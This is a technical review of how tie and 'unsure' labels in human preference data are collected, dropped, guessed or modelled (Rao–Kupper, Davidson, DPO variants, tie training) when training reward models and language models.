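These practices leave researchers with little data for studying ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* lists the lack of real preference data with human tie labels as a limitation of its experiments, and describes such data as expensive and slow to collect. Some does exist, including the MultiPref ties that *ResponseRank* ignored.

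Training can preserve a middle label when the model predicts categories instead of the winner of a pair. Lambert describes process reward models, which judge each step in a chain of reasoning. Each step is labeled correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1), and the model learns to predict all three as separate classes. Neutral steps therefore stay in the data without being treated as correct or incorrect.

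Lambert's code example also marks unlabelled positions with −100, and the training program skips them when it calculates the loss. The format therefore keeps a neutral judgement separate from a missing one. A comparison form could similarly give ties their own class and treat cannot-judge reports as missing labels.

An annotator may label a step neutral without being in doubt, for example when certain that the step only restates the problem and is neither right nor wrong. A developer who wants to combine the steps into one score for the whole solution must also decide, after training rather than before it, whether a neutral step counts in the solution's favour, against it or not at all.

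### What developers no longer disclose

Chalkidis examined the public documents for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each, including how annotators gave their judgements, whether the developer filtered the data, and how the developer used it. He graded each answer from 0 (no information) to 4 (a complete account). Only the GPT, Claude and Llama projects earned high grades, and only for their early models. Most of the useful information dates from 2022 and 2023.

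Filtering is one of the least documented steps. Chalkidis found no information on whether Google or Alibaba filtered their preference data, and none from OpenAI for GPT-4 or later models. For Llama 4, Meta mentions AI classifiers that select "high-quality prompts and responses". Such classifiers might remove pairs that annotators found hard to choose between, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. The 2025 documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain whether or how the developers used human comparisons in training.

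Chalkidis does not rule out commercial secrecy, but he gives more weight to other explanations. Developers' reports now focus on new abilities, such as reasoning and using software tools, and there may be little new to report about human feedback. Developers also rely increasingly on AI systems for judgements and training examples.

The problem of doubt also arises with AI annotators. AlpacaFarm's developers instructed ChatGPT to choose the better of two responses, but its output often stated that neither was better. Their software could not convert these answers into labels. One remedy was to make words such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely in the output. This produced more usable labels, but it also replaced reports of a tie with forced guesses.

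The survey has limits. It is a working paper by one author, last updated in September 2025, and it leaves out several developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of the open OLMo models. According to its overall summary, developers exclude ties and preferences in the lowest tier. That is true of InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 data, but Touvron and colleagues kept the lowest tier for Llama 2. When a public document doesn't mention a practice, that is also weak evidence about what the company does internally.

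Research papers from 2025 and 2026 describe their annotation forms more fully, but none of those found describes paying annotators for honestly reporting doubt through a tie or "cannot judge" option.

### The record, and what annotators' pay rewarded

The table brings the cases together. "Not found" means that the search found no statement on the point.

| Pipeline | Where doubt could appear | Share of labels | Treatment in training | Did pay depend on honest doubt? |
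|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | "Tie" or "can't tell" | Not found | Ties at 0.5, "can't tell" left out | Not found |
| InstructGPT, 2022, according to Chalkidis | Ties within a ranking | Not found | Tied pairs dropped | Not found |
| Anthropic, 2022, according to Bai and colleagues | Buttons near the middle | Not found | Weakest preferences dropped | No, workers earned a rate per task or per hour |
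| AlpacaFarm, 2023 | "Slightly better" | About 18% | Ordinary choices | No, workers earned 25 cents per pair |
| Llama 2, 2023, according to Touvron and colleagues | "Negligibly better / unsure" | Growing, but no percentages in the text | Ordinary choices | Not found |
| Llama 3, 2024 | "Slightly better" or "marginally better" | Not found | Dropped | Not found |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024 | No tie option | No ties recorded | Forced guesses when responses seemed equal | Not found |
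| GPT-5 and Claude 4, 2025, according to Chalkidis | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The two projects with known pay arrangements rewarded speed more than careful reports of doubt. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers per task, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge encouraged quicker conversations. These workers made 80 to 85% of its regular group's comparisons in a typical week. Anthropic paid workers from Upwork, another hiring platform, by the hour. It aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage and gave bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who had technical problems.

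That project paid workers the same for choosing a button near the middle as for any other, so they had no financial reason to hide their doubt. But they also had little financial reason to spend five minutes checking a claim when they could pick a response and move on.

AlpacaFarm's workers were in a similar position. They were paid 25 cents per pair and earned a median of $21 an hour, which works out to 84 pairs an hour, or about 43 seconds each. To get the job, they had to agree with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test questions. The researchers had picked questions on which most of them agreed, so the test rewarded workers for finding the expected winner but gave them no practice in recognising pairs without one. OpenAI also chose its InstructGPT annotators partly by how well their rankings agreed with its researchers'.

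The payment rules in the previous section would have been hard to add to some of these projects because they depend on gold questions that annotators cannot distinguish from ordinary ones. At Anthropic and Meta, annotators wrote their own prompts and compared new responses to them, so nobody could have prepared the right answers in advance. Bai and colleagues concluded that the usual checks, which use known answers and repeated items, did not easily fit open-ended conversations.

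Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between responses was harder. Basing pay on those scores would have penalised the people working on the pairs where honest doubt was most likely.

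## What does a reward model learn when doubtful comparisons are dropped or guessed?

Most of the documented pipelines either deleted doubtful comparisons or trained on them as ordinary choices. Either treatment can make a reward model learn the wrong score gap between two responses, and more data does not correct the error. The size and direction of the error depend on how ties arise, and statisticians have two classical models of this.

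### Two models of ties

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to a tie. Each response has a strength, equal to e raised to the power of its score, and the model divides the probability between responses A and B in proportion to their strengths. If A's strength is 2 and B's is 1, the model predicts that annotators will choose A two times in three.

Rao and Kupper added ties to the model in 1967, and Davidson added them in a different way in 1970. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which applies both versions to rankings of AI models, gives formulas equivalent to these, where a and b are the strengths of A and B:

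| Outcome | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred | a / (a + κb) | a / (a + b + ν√(ab)) |
| B preferred | b / (κa + b) | b / (a + b + ν√(ab)) |
| Tie | (κ² − 1)ab / ((a + κb)(κa + b)) | ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)) |

The tie parameters, κ and ν, set how common ties are. When κ = 1 or ν = 0, ties have zero probability and the corresponding model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind each version in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Rao and Kupper assumed that judges cannot perceive very small differences, so a judge declares a tie unless the difference she perceives passes a threshold, which is ln κ on the scale of reward-model scores. Davidson started from R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, under which the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B must always equal a/b. He also required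 the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of choosing A and B.

### One pair under both treatments

Suppose the true odds between two responses are 2 to 1, with κ = 2 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. These values make the models comparable, because under both of them annotators call a third of equally good pairs ties. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) gives this share as ν/(2 + ν) for Davidson's model. For Rao–Kupper it is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

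| | Rao–Kupper, κ = 2 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators prefer A | 50% | 45.3% |
| Annotators prefer B | 20% | 22.7% |
| Annotators report a tie | 30% | 32.0% |
| True odds of A | 2 | 2 |
| Odds after dropping ties | 2.5 | 2 |
| Odds after fair guesses | 1.86 | 1.59 |

Dropping the ties in the Rao–Kupper column leaves 50 choices of A for every 20 of B, or odds of 2.5. If annotators had to choose and flipped a fair coin for each tie, A and B would each gain 15 points, making the odds 65 to 35, or 1.86.

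Dropping ties exaggerates A's advantage under Rao–Kupper because the threshold turns a larger fraction of the weaker response's wins into ties. B's share falls by 40%, from 33% to 20%, while A's falls by 25%. Under Davidson's model both shares fall by 32%, so A's odds among the remaining choices are still exactly 2.

The same pattern holds for any two unequal responses. Under Rao–Kupper, dropping ties always changes the score gap by more than fair guessing does. Under Davidson's model, dropping changes nothing and guessing always shrinks the gap. So neither treatment is less distorting in general. For two responses of nearly equal quality, the effect depends only on t, the share of equal pairs that annotators call ties. The learned gap is the true gap multiplied by these factors:

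| How ties arise | Ties dropped | Ties guessed fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 1 + t | 1 − t² |
| Davidson | 1 | 1 − t |

When t is one third, dropping doubtful comparisons increases small reward gaps by 33% under the Rao–Kupper model, and guessing their labels reduces the gaps by 11%. Under Davidson's model, guessing reduces the gaps by 33%.

A developer who has recorded ties can check which model fits better by looking at pairs in which one response is much better than the other. At true odds of 100 to 1, Davidson's model predicts ties on 9% of pairs, while Rao–Kupper predicts them on 1.5%. Both models may fit poorly, because they make the chance of a tie depend only on the gap between the responses. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) proposes a model of games in which that chance also depends on the players' average strength. This could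 matter for AI text if annotators find two excellent responses harder to separate than two mediocre ones, as Bai and colleagues expected.

None of these distortions changes which response scores higher, so a test that only counts correct winners would miss them. They matter when a developer trains a language model on the scores. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of DPO, in which training multiplies the model's own odds of producing A rather than B by

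(learned odds)^(1/β)

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. At β = 0.1, true odds of 2 multiply the model's odds by 1,024. The multiplier is about 9,500 if the learned odds are 2.5, about 490 if they are 1.86, and about 100 if they are 1.59. Real training seldom reaches this ideal, but the formula shows how a modest error in the gap can grow.

Tie rates differ between topics and between annotators, so the stretch differs too, and the language model would learn some preferences too strongly relative to others. A uniform stretch would do little harm, since the developer could offset it by raising β.

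### Random guesses in theory and simulation

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* derives the effect of forced guesses under the Rao–Kupper model, assuming that annotators guess fairly. If d is the true score gap, the gap that a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from unlimited data is

d + ln[(2κ + (1 + κ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + κ² + 2κe^(−d))]

In the worked example, e^(−d) is 0.5 and κ is 2, so the fraction is 6.5/7. Multiplying the true odds of 2 by this fraction gives 1.86, as in the table. The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so guessing shrinks the gap, but never by more than ln((1 + κ²)/(2κ)). This limit is 0.22 for κ = 2, 0.96 for κ = 5 and 1.62 for κ = 10.

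The paper tests the theory with an invented reward function and simulated annotators who follow the Rao–Kupper model. It trains two copies of the same neural network on the simulated data, one with the ordinary loss and ties replaced by random choices, and the other with a loss that keeps the ties. The average error in the score gap was larger with random choices, by 0.021 for κ = 2, 0.024 for κ = 5 and 0.035 for κ = 10.

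These differences go in the predicted direction but are small compared with the theoretical limits. The paper does not report each network's error, so it is unclear by what fraction keeping the ties reduced it. The test also favours the loss that keeps ties, because that loss assumes the same model that generated the data. The experiment never drops the ties, so it cannot show whether dropping them is better or worse than guessing.

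For datasets without ties, the paper also proposes subtracting the calculated shrinkage from the score gap during training. On Anthropic's public comparisons, this correction raised a very small language model's test accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4% at κ = 5. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's responses in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons where they named a winner.

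Removing the shrinkage probably did not cause these gains. An exact correction rescales the gaps without changing which response scores higher, so it should not affect accuracy. The dataset also fits the theory poorly, since Bai and colleagues had already removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences. If Rao and Kupper's account of ties is right, that removal would have stretched the gaps, so the correction would need to shrink them.

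AI systems that relabelled the same dataset for the paper found few ties. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 marked 847 as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553. Forced guesses may therefore be less common in this dataset than the paper assumes, although an AI system may not call a tie when a person would.

### Guesses that favour one kind of response

Guesses that favour neither response act like a target of 0.5, so they weaken the reward model's preferences without introducing new ones. Guesses that favour longer or more fluent responses can do more harm.

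Suppose annotators in the Rao–Kupper example always settle a tie by choosing the longer response. If A is longer, it receives all 30 points from the ties, and its odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1. If B is longer, the split is 50–50, and the reward model scores the two equally. When two responses are equally good, the longer one wins two thirds of the time. The reward model will score the longer response higher unless the true odds against it are at least 2:1.

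These guesses can therefore reverse the order of two responses, which fair guesses never do on average. If annotators choose the longer response in 60% of ties, the odds in favour of the longer of two equally good responses are 1.14. At β = 0.1, the formula for the ideal result of DPO turns this into a factor of almost 4 in favour of the longer response.

More data makes this problem harder to notice, because it averages out the random noise but leaves the bias. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI judges that favour long responses, where judging more examples gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The paper also lists human raters' preference for longer responses among the artefacts that models can learn by mistake.

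Bias from the order in which responses are displayed is easier to deal with than bias from length or fluency. If annotators settle ties by clicking the first response and the form randomises the order, each response benefits equally often, so the guesses behave like coin flips. The reward model also cannot learn to prefer whichever response comes first, because it scores each one separately. Randomising the order does not remove the influence of length and fluency, because they are properties of the text itself.

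A search found no study that measured how human annotators guess when a form has no tie button, but it did find a little evidence about AI judges. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) looked at pairs on which a single AI judge and a vote among several reward models disagreed about whether the label was reliable. The two responses were usually of similar quality. When both were harmful, Yeh and Li estimate that the AI judge picked the originally preferred one about half the time, as it would by guessing at random.

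### Dropping as a missing-data problem

When annotators can report doubt, dropping the comparisons they mark as unsure keeps biased guesses out of the reward model's training data, but it also changes which topics and pairs the data includes.

Suppose hard topics, such as tax law and medicine, make up 20% of a batch of 1,000 comparisons. Annotators mark 60% of the hard comparisons and 10% of the others as unsure. Dropping the unsure labels leaves 80 hard comparisons and 720 others. The batch shrinks by a fifth, but the share of hard topics falls by half, from 20% to 10%.

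The developer can restore the balance by counting each remaining hard comparison 2.5 times and each of the others 1.11 times, so that the two groups again count for 200 and 800. This works if, within each topic, the comparisons that annotators dropped resemble the ones that remain. Even then, 80 hard judgements stand in for 200, so a mistake in any of them has more influence.

Weighting by topic does not help if the pairs annotators drop within a topic differ from the pairs they keep. Under the Rao–Kupper model, a comparison is kept only if the annotator perceives a large enough difference, so the remaining comparisons on tax questions make the responses look further apart than they are. Statisticians call the dropped labels "missing not at random" because whether a label is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for everything the developer can observe. Under Davidson's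 model, by contrast, the remaining choices have the right odds.

When annotators report that they cannot judge a comparison and those reports are dropped, the remaining labels also depend on who felt able to judge. The labels on the 80 hard comparisons may come from annotators with relevant training, or from annotators who did not notice how hard the question was. If an annotator recognises that she cannot verify a drug dosage, the dataset loses her label but keeps that of an overconfident colleague.

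Frauen and colleagues argue that developers should state what they assume about missing preference labels and test how much their conclusions depend on it. They mention methods such as partial identification, which calculates the range of answers consistent with the data. In the Rao–Kupper example, annotators prefer A 50% of the time and report ties 30% of the time. If those ties could go either way in a forced choice, A's share would lie between 50% and 80%, and the odds of A over B between 1 and 4. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not try these methods on unsure labels. Developers can use them only if they record the comparisons they drop.

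### Evidence that removing difficult pairs helps

Several experiments nevertheless support removing ambiguous or difficult pairs. Llama 3's filter used annotators' ratings, but most of these studies used a model's score to choose which pairs to remove. Results from model-based filtering apply to unsure labels only to the extent that people and models find the same pairs difficult.

Chen and colleagues compared dropping near-ties with training on them as ordinary choices. They had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the translations with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one recorded as the winner. Training with DPO on the clear pairs alone produced better translations than training on both sets, even though the winners in the tied pairs were chosen by score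 rather than at random. A similar test on summaries gave the same result.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on Anthropic's data and measured the absolute difference between the scores it gave the two responses in each pair. They trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest differences. They then used each reward model to train a language model and had GPT-4 compare the language model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset.

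| Language model | Win rate with all pairs | Best win rate with random pairs | Best win rate with large-gap pairs | Large-gap pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The comparison with random subsets shows that which pairs were kept mattered, as well as how many. Each figure for a subset is the best of several sizes tested, so the reported gains are somewhat larger than a developer should expect. Win rates generally fell when the filter was too strict, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the remaining pairs taught an oversimplified preference. Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps were less than 50% accurate.

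Filtering left the reward models' accuracy on test comparisons about the same but raised their "calibrated accuracy", which Lin and colleagues calculate by applying the logistic function to the score gap. The filtered models therefore gave wider gaps without being right more often. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping close pairs would produce this widening. The language models also improved, which suggests that wider gaps can be useful in practice, at least with the training settings in these experiments.

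Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed pairs that other models had trouble learning. They split the data in half, trained models on each half with DPO, and measured those models' loss on the other half. Keeping only the 50% of pairs with the lowest loss raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an AI-judged test, by 9 to 16% compared with ordinary DPO.

A high loss reflects disagreement between the model and the annotator rather than doubt. A pair the model scores as equal has a loss of 0.69, and the loss is higher only when the model favours the response the annotator rejected. The filter therefore removes the strongest disagreements before it reaches the near-ties. Some of those disagreements could be expert judgements the model has not yet learned. Mislabelling does not seem to be the main explanation, since reversing the labels of the hardest 40%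 did not prevent the drop in performance.

Larger models could also use more of the difficult pairs. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A fixed rule for discarding pairs could therefore become too strict as models grow.

Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets. The most consistent method removed a pair when more than half of six public reward models scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. It gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, as measured by a separate reward model. Reversing the labels of the same pairs did worse on every dataset, and often worse than no cleaning.

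A look at 50 pairs that this method flagged in the HelpSteer2 dataset suggests why. Many of the prompts were greetings, vague questions, or requests to describe products that the prompt gave no information about. Neither response to such a prompt can be much better than the other, so a developer loses little by dropping the pair.

Yeh and Li report that removing 20% to 30% of comparisons works best, but their results vary. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, removing more of the pairs with the lowest reward gaps steadily lowered the average reward. They also report a "win-tie rate", which counts a tie as a success for the cleaned data. If a quarter of comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each score 62.5%, so a win-tie rate above 50% does not establish an improvement.

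*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes keeping, rather than discarding, the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, on the grounds that they are the most informative.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that the training method makes a difference. They split UltraFeedback's response pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, and trained models with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps did worst. But using DPO only on the clearer pairs, then training the model to imitate the preferred response in each close pair, worked better than using DPO on all the pairs.

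Imitation ignores the rejected response, so the chosen response needs to be good but doesn't need to be the better of the two. Imitation is therefore a reasonable use of a tie between two good answers, but a poor use of a tie between two bad answers or of a cannot-judge report where nobody has checked either answer.

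## Does training improve when ties are kept?

A developer who keeps ties can give them a target of 0.5, or use a loss that treats a tie as a third outcome. In experiments so far, both methods have changed ordinary test scores only slightly and inconsistently. Ties have been more useful for stopping a model from strongly preferring one of two equal responses, and for reducing its reliance on irrelevant features. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ties that researchers constructed or inferred from scores.

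### Losses with a third outcome

Chen and colleagues, who found that near-ties made translations worse when DPO treated them as ordinary choices, also built two versions of DPO that recognise ties. DPO-RK uses the Rao–Kupper model and DPO-D uses Davidson's. In DPO-RK, the loss for a choice of A is

−log s(d − ln κ)

and the loss for a tie, leaving out a constant, is

−log s(d − ln κ) − log s(−d − ln κ)

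The tie loss is lowest at d = 0, so it pulls the two scores together, as a target of 0.5 does. The losses differ in how strongly they push the scores apart or pull them together. The table gives the force of each at d = 2, with κ and ν set, as in Chen et al., so that half of all equal pairs end in ties.

| Loss | Push apart from a choice of A | Pull together from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ties at 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
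| Rao–Kupper | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Davidson | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Both new losses also push the model harder on non-tied pairs than Bradley–Terry does, so a model trained with either one may improve for reasons unrelated to ties.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model on equal numbers of clear and tied pairs, and a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model on data in which about 15% of pairs were ties. Adding the ties made ordinary DPO perform worse. With the ties included, DPO-RK and DPO-D performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on the clear pairs alone, but they did not raise the best score.

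The new models reached that score while staying closer to the model they started from. Chen and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which is larger the more a model's output probabilities have changed. Developers usually want it to be small, because a model that has changed a lot may have lost other abilities.

The difference was larger on held-out translation pairs, half of them clear and half tied. The researchers used each model's score gaps to classify the pairs under the Rao–Kupper model. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs recognised 87% of the clear pairs but 33% of the ties, for an overall accuracy of 60%. DPO-RK recognised 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties, for an overall accuracy of 73%.

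The model trained without ties also gave many tied pairs very large score gaps. The gaps averaged close to zero, but their standard deviation was 13.2, compared with 1.3 for DPO-RK. A gap of 13 corresponds to near certainty that one response is better, so dropping the ties had produced a model that often scored two translations far apart when the scoring metric rated them almost the same.

### Three-way preferences in TODO

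*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also puts the Rao–Kupper model into DPO. It gives an example of a tie from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave a score of 8.5 to each of two correct answers to a question about the dancer Ninette de Valois. A widely used version of the dataset marks one of them as preferred. That answer ends with "Confidence: 95%", so ordinary training on the pair pushes a model slightly towards adding such statements.

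"TODO: Enhancing LLM Alignment with Ternary Preferences" trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on samples of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, once with DPO and once with TODO for each sample. Ties, meaning pairs whose two responses had the same quality score, made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of a sample. Because the sample size was fixed, each tie replaced a clear comparison.

On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of ten, Mistral's score with TODO fell from 6.74 without ties to 6.24 when 30% of the pairs were ties. Llama 3's score rose from 6.74 without ties to 6.91 with 20% ties, then fell to about 6.7 with 30%.

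TODO often beat DPO, even when the data contained no ties. Without ties, Mistral scored 6.74 with TODO and 6.46 with DPO. Its average on six multiple-choice tests was 71.0% with TODO and 66.2% with DPO, and adding 20% ties raised the TODO average by only 0.15 points. Most of TODO's advantage therefore seems to come from the threshold it applies to non-tied choices. The multiple-choice results also varied erratically with the share of ties. Mistral's average with DPO rose to 70.6% with 10% ties and dropped to 65.6% with 30%.

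One of the tests used ties reported by people. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two AI models. They compared training on data without ties to training on data in which 17% of the votes were ties.

| Method | Accuracy, no ties | Accuracy, 17% ties | MT Bench, no ties | MT Bench, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% | 5.50 | 5.71 |
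| TODO | 76.8% | 78.5% | 5.52 | 5.83 |

Both of TODO's scores rose when the human ties went in, which is encouraging, but the gain in accuracy is small. The percentages fit a test of 1,500 pairs, the size the researchers used for UltraFeedback, and the gain would then be 25 more correct answers. In the matching experiment on UltraFeedback, 20% ties lowered TODO's accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4%.

### Ties as a target of 0.5

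A target of 0.5 is simpler because it needs no tie parameter and leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that this is enough because a reward model has to learn which responses people tend to prefer and doesn't need to predict how often they will call a tie.

The theory assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. Suppose this share is 80%. If annotators must choose, 80% of labels are 1 (for A) and 20% are 0 (for B). If they can report ties, 60% of labels could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5 (a tie). Both sets average 0.8, so with unlimited data they would produce the same reward model. The labels in the second set vary less, so a limited sample gives a more reliable result.

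Real annotators may not report ties in those proportions. In the Rao–Kupper example from the previous section, giving ties a target of 0.5 turns true odds of 2 into learned odds of 1.86, just as fair guesses did. A target of 0.5 thus removes the noise of guessing but keeps its bias. The Rao–Kupper loss would recover the true odds if annotators behave as that model assumes.

Liu and colleagues used simulated annotators to test the benefit of keeping ties. They scored responses from public preference data with a large reward model and generated labels from the scores. They then trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on either forced choices or labels that included ties. On RewardBench, a test that covers chat, safety and reasoning, including ties raised accuracy from 76.7% to 80.2% for Llama and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma. On test pairs from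 the same source as the training data, accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

The simulation results favour the tie option. When response A had a 65% chance of being preferred, a simulated annotator with no tie button chose B, the weaker response, 35% of the time. An annotator with a tie button reported a tie 70% of the time and chose A otherwise, so it never chose B. Human annotators with a tie button still make mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller with them.

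A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 comparisons. The columns marked RB show RewardBench scores, and "same source" refers to test pairs drawn from the original dataset.

| Share of ties | Clear comparisons | Llama, same source | Llama, RB | Gemma, same source | Gemma, RB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32,768 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 24,576 | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
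| 50% | 16,384 | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 8,192 | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0 | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Both models failed when trained only on ties. A reward model can meet every target of 0.5 by giving all responses the same score, and nothing then trains it to rank a good response above a bad one. Its loss is then ln 2, or 0.693, which is what Liu and colleagues measured.

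Replacing between 25% and 75% of the clear comparisons with ties helped slightly on test pairs from the same source and had mixed effects on RewardBench. At 75%, the models did about as well as with none replaced, even though they had only a quarter as many clear comparisons.

Keeping some ties also made the models' probabilities far less extreme. Without ties, the loss on test comparisons was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every pair even odds. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. The models trained without ties ranked most pairs correctly but were much too confident, which resembles the large gaps Chen and colleagues found.

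A fixed total suits the question of which comparisons to collect. A developer who already has the ties faces a different choice, since dropping them does not add clear comparisons in their place. Liu and colleagues point out that dropping them leaves a smaller dataset, which would probably do worse than their 0% row.

### How ties remove weight from irrelevant features

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026), by Moya, Thornley and colleagues, gives a more specific reason to keep ties. It proposes a method called tie training to address spurious features, which correlate with quality in the training data but don't contribute to it. Length is a common example. If good answers tend to be long, a model may learn to favour length itself, even when the longer answer is worse.

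This can happen even when every label is correct, because training raises the weight on any feature that winners tend to have more of than losers. If better hotels in the data usually have higher street numbers, training raises the weight on street number as well as on quality. More comparisons of the same kind do not help, because the winners will still tend to have higher street numbers. Moya, Thornley and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some weight on such features remains even with unlimited data.

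Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses and labels each as an ordinary choice with a randomly picked winner. The developer can also include each pair twice, once with each response as the winner. On average, both methods have the same effect as a target of 0.5, so the developer doesn't have to change the loss.

Suppose a reward model scores two equally good hotels and gives one of them 1 point more because its street number is higher. If the random label favours that hotel, training pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.27, and if it favours the other, training pulls them together with a gradient of 0.73. On average, training pulls the scores together with a gradient of 0.23, which lowers the weight on street number. The weight on quality does not change, because the hotels are equally good. The average gradient falls to zero once street number no longer affects the score.

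A developer could instead look for pairs in which the better hotel has the lower street number. These comparisons reduce the weight faster than ties do, but too many of them would make it negative, and the model would start to penalize high numbers. The developer also has to know which feature is causing the problem. Ties work on any feature that differs between the two responses, including ones nobody has thought of.

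Moya, Thornley and colleagues tested the method by having the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model recommend one of two invented hotels. The better hotel depended on price, star rating, amenities and distance to a convention centre. Other details, such as street number, building age and lobby size, were irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. The researchers then tested the model with this correlation intact, removed and reversed.

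| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant details similar | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant details very different | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties made almost no difference while the correlation held, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have concluded that the ties were useless. This may be one reason ordinary benchmarks show such small effects.

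The researchers added the ties to the full set of clear comparisons, so the models trained with ties also saw more data. The extra data cannot explain the 10-point gap between the two kinds of tie, since both sets of ties were the same size. It could explain part of the rise from 64% to 77%, but a separate experiment with a small neural network makes this less likely. In that experiment, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25% as the number of clear comparisons grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 comparisons.

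These were near-ties rather than exact ones, so the method tolerates small differences in quality. The test was easier than real data would be in other respects. The correlation was almost perfect, the features were fields in a form, and the researchers knew which hotel was better because they had written the formula.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tie has no effect on training if the model already gives both responses the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies how to pick the most useful ties. The simplest method is to train a model on the clear comparisons, use it to score the tied pairs, and keep the pairs with the largest score gaps. Because the two responses in a tie are equally good, any gap must come from features that should not affect the score.

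The researchers tested the rule on a new hotel task and an emoji task. For the emoji task, they took pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and inserted more emojis into the safe one, so that the number of emojis predicted the winner. Each tie paired a safe response containing emojis with the same response without them. The table shows accuracy with the correlations reversed, after training on 500 ties.

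| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, training on 300 selected ties worked better than training on 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the researchers used more of the available ties, since both methods choose the same set when they use every tie. A rule that needs more computation, which estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on irrelevant features, did about as well on the hotel task and somewhat worse on the emoji task.

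Moya and colleagues made every tie by editing a copy of the better response, so they knew the two versions were equal or nearly equal in quality. They did not address how to obtain reliable ties. A developer could ask a language model to rewrite a response without changing its quality, then have annotators confirm the two versions are equally good.

### A case where ties made little difference

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared dropping ties with giving them a target of 0.5, and found no consistent pattern. It trained world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action, on a maze, a sliding-tile puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban. A program that knew the true outcome compared two predictions at a time, and declared a tie when both were equally far from that outcome.

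The researchers trained each model on 10,000 labels, choosing comparisons either at random or with their own method, and repeated each run five times. The largest differences were in Sokoban, where including ties lowered the average error from 0.115 to 0.086 with random selection but raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 with their method. Most of the differences across the three games fell within the margin of error.

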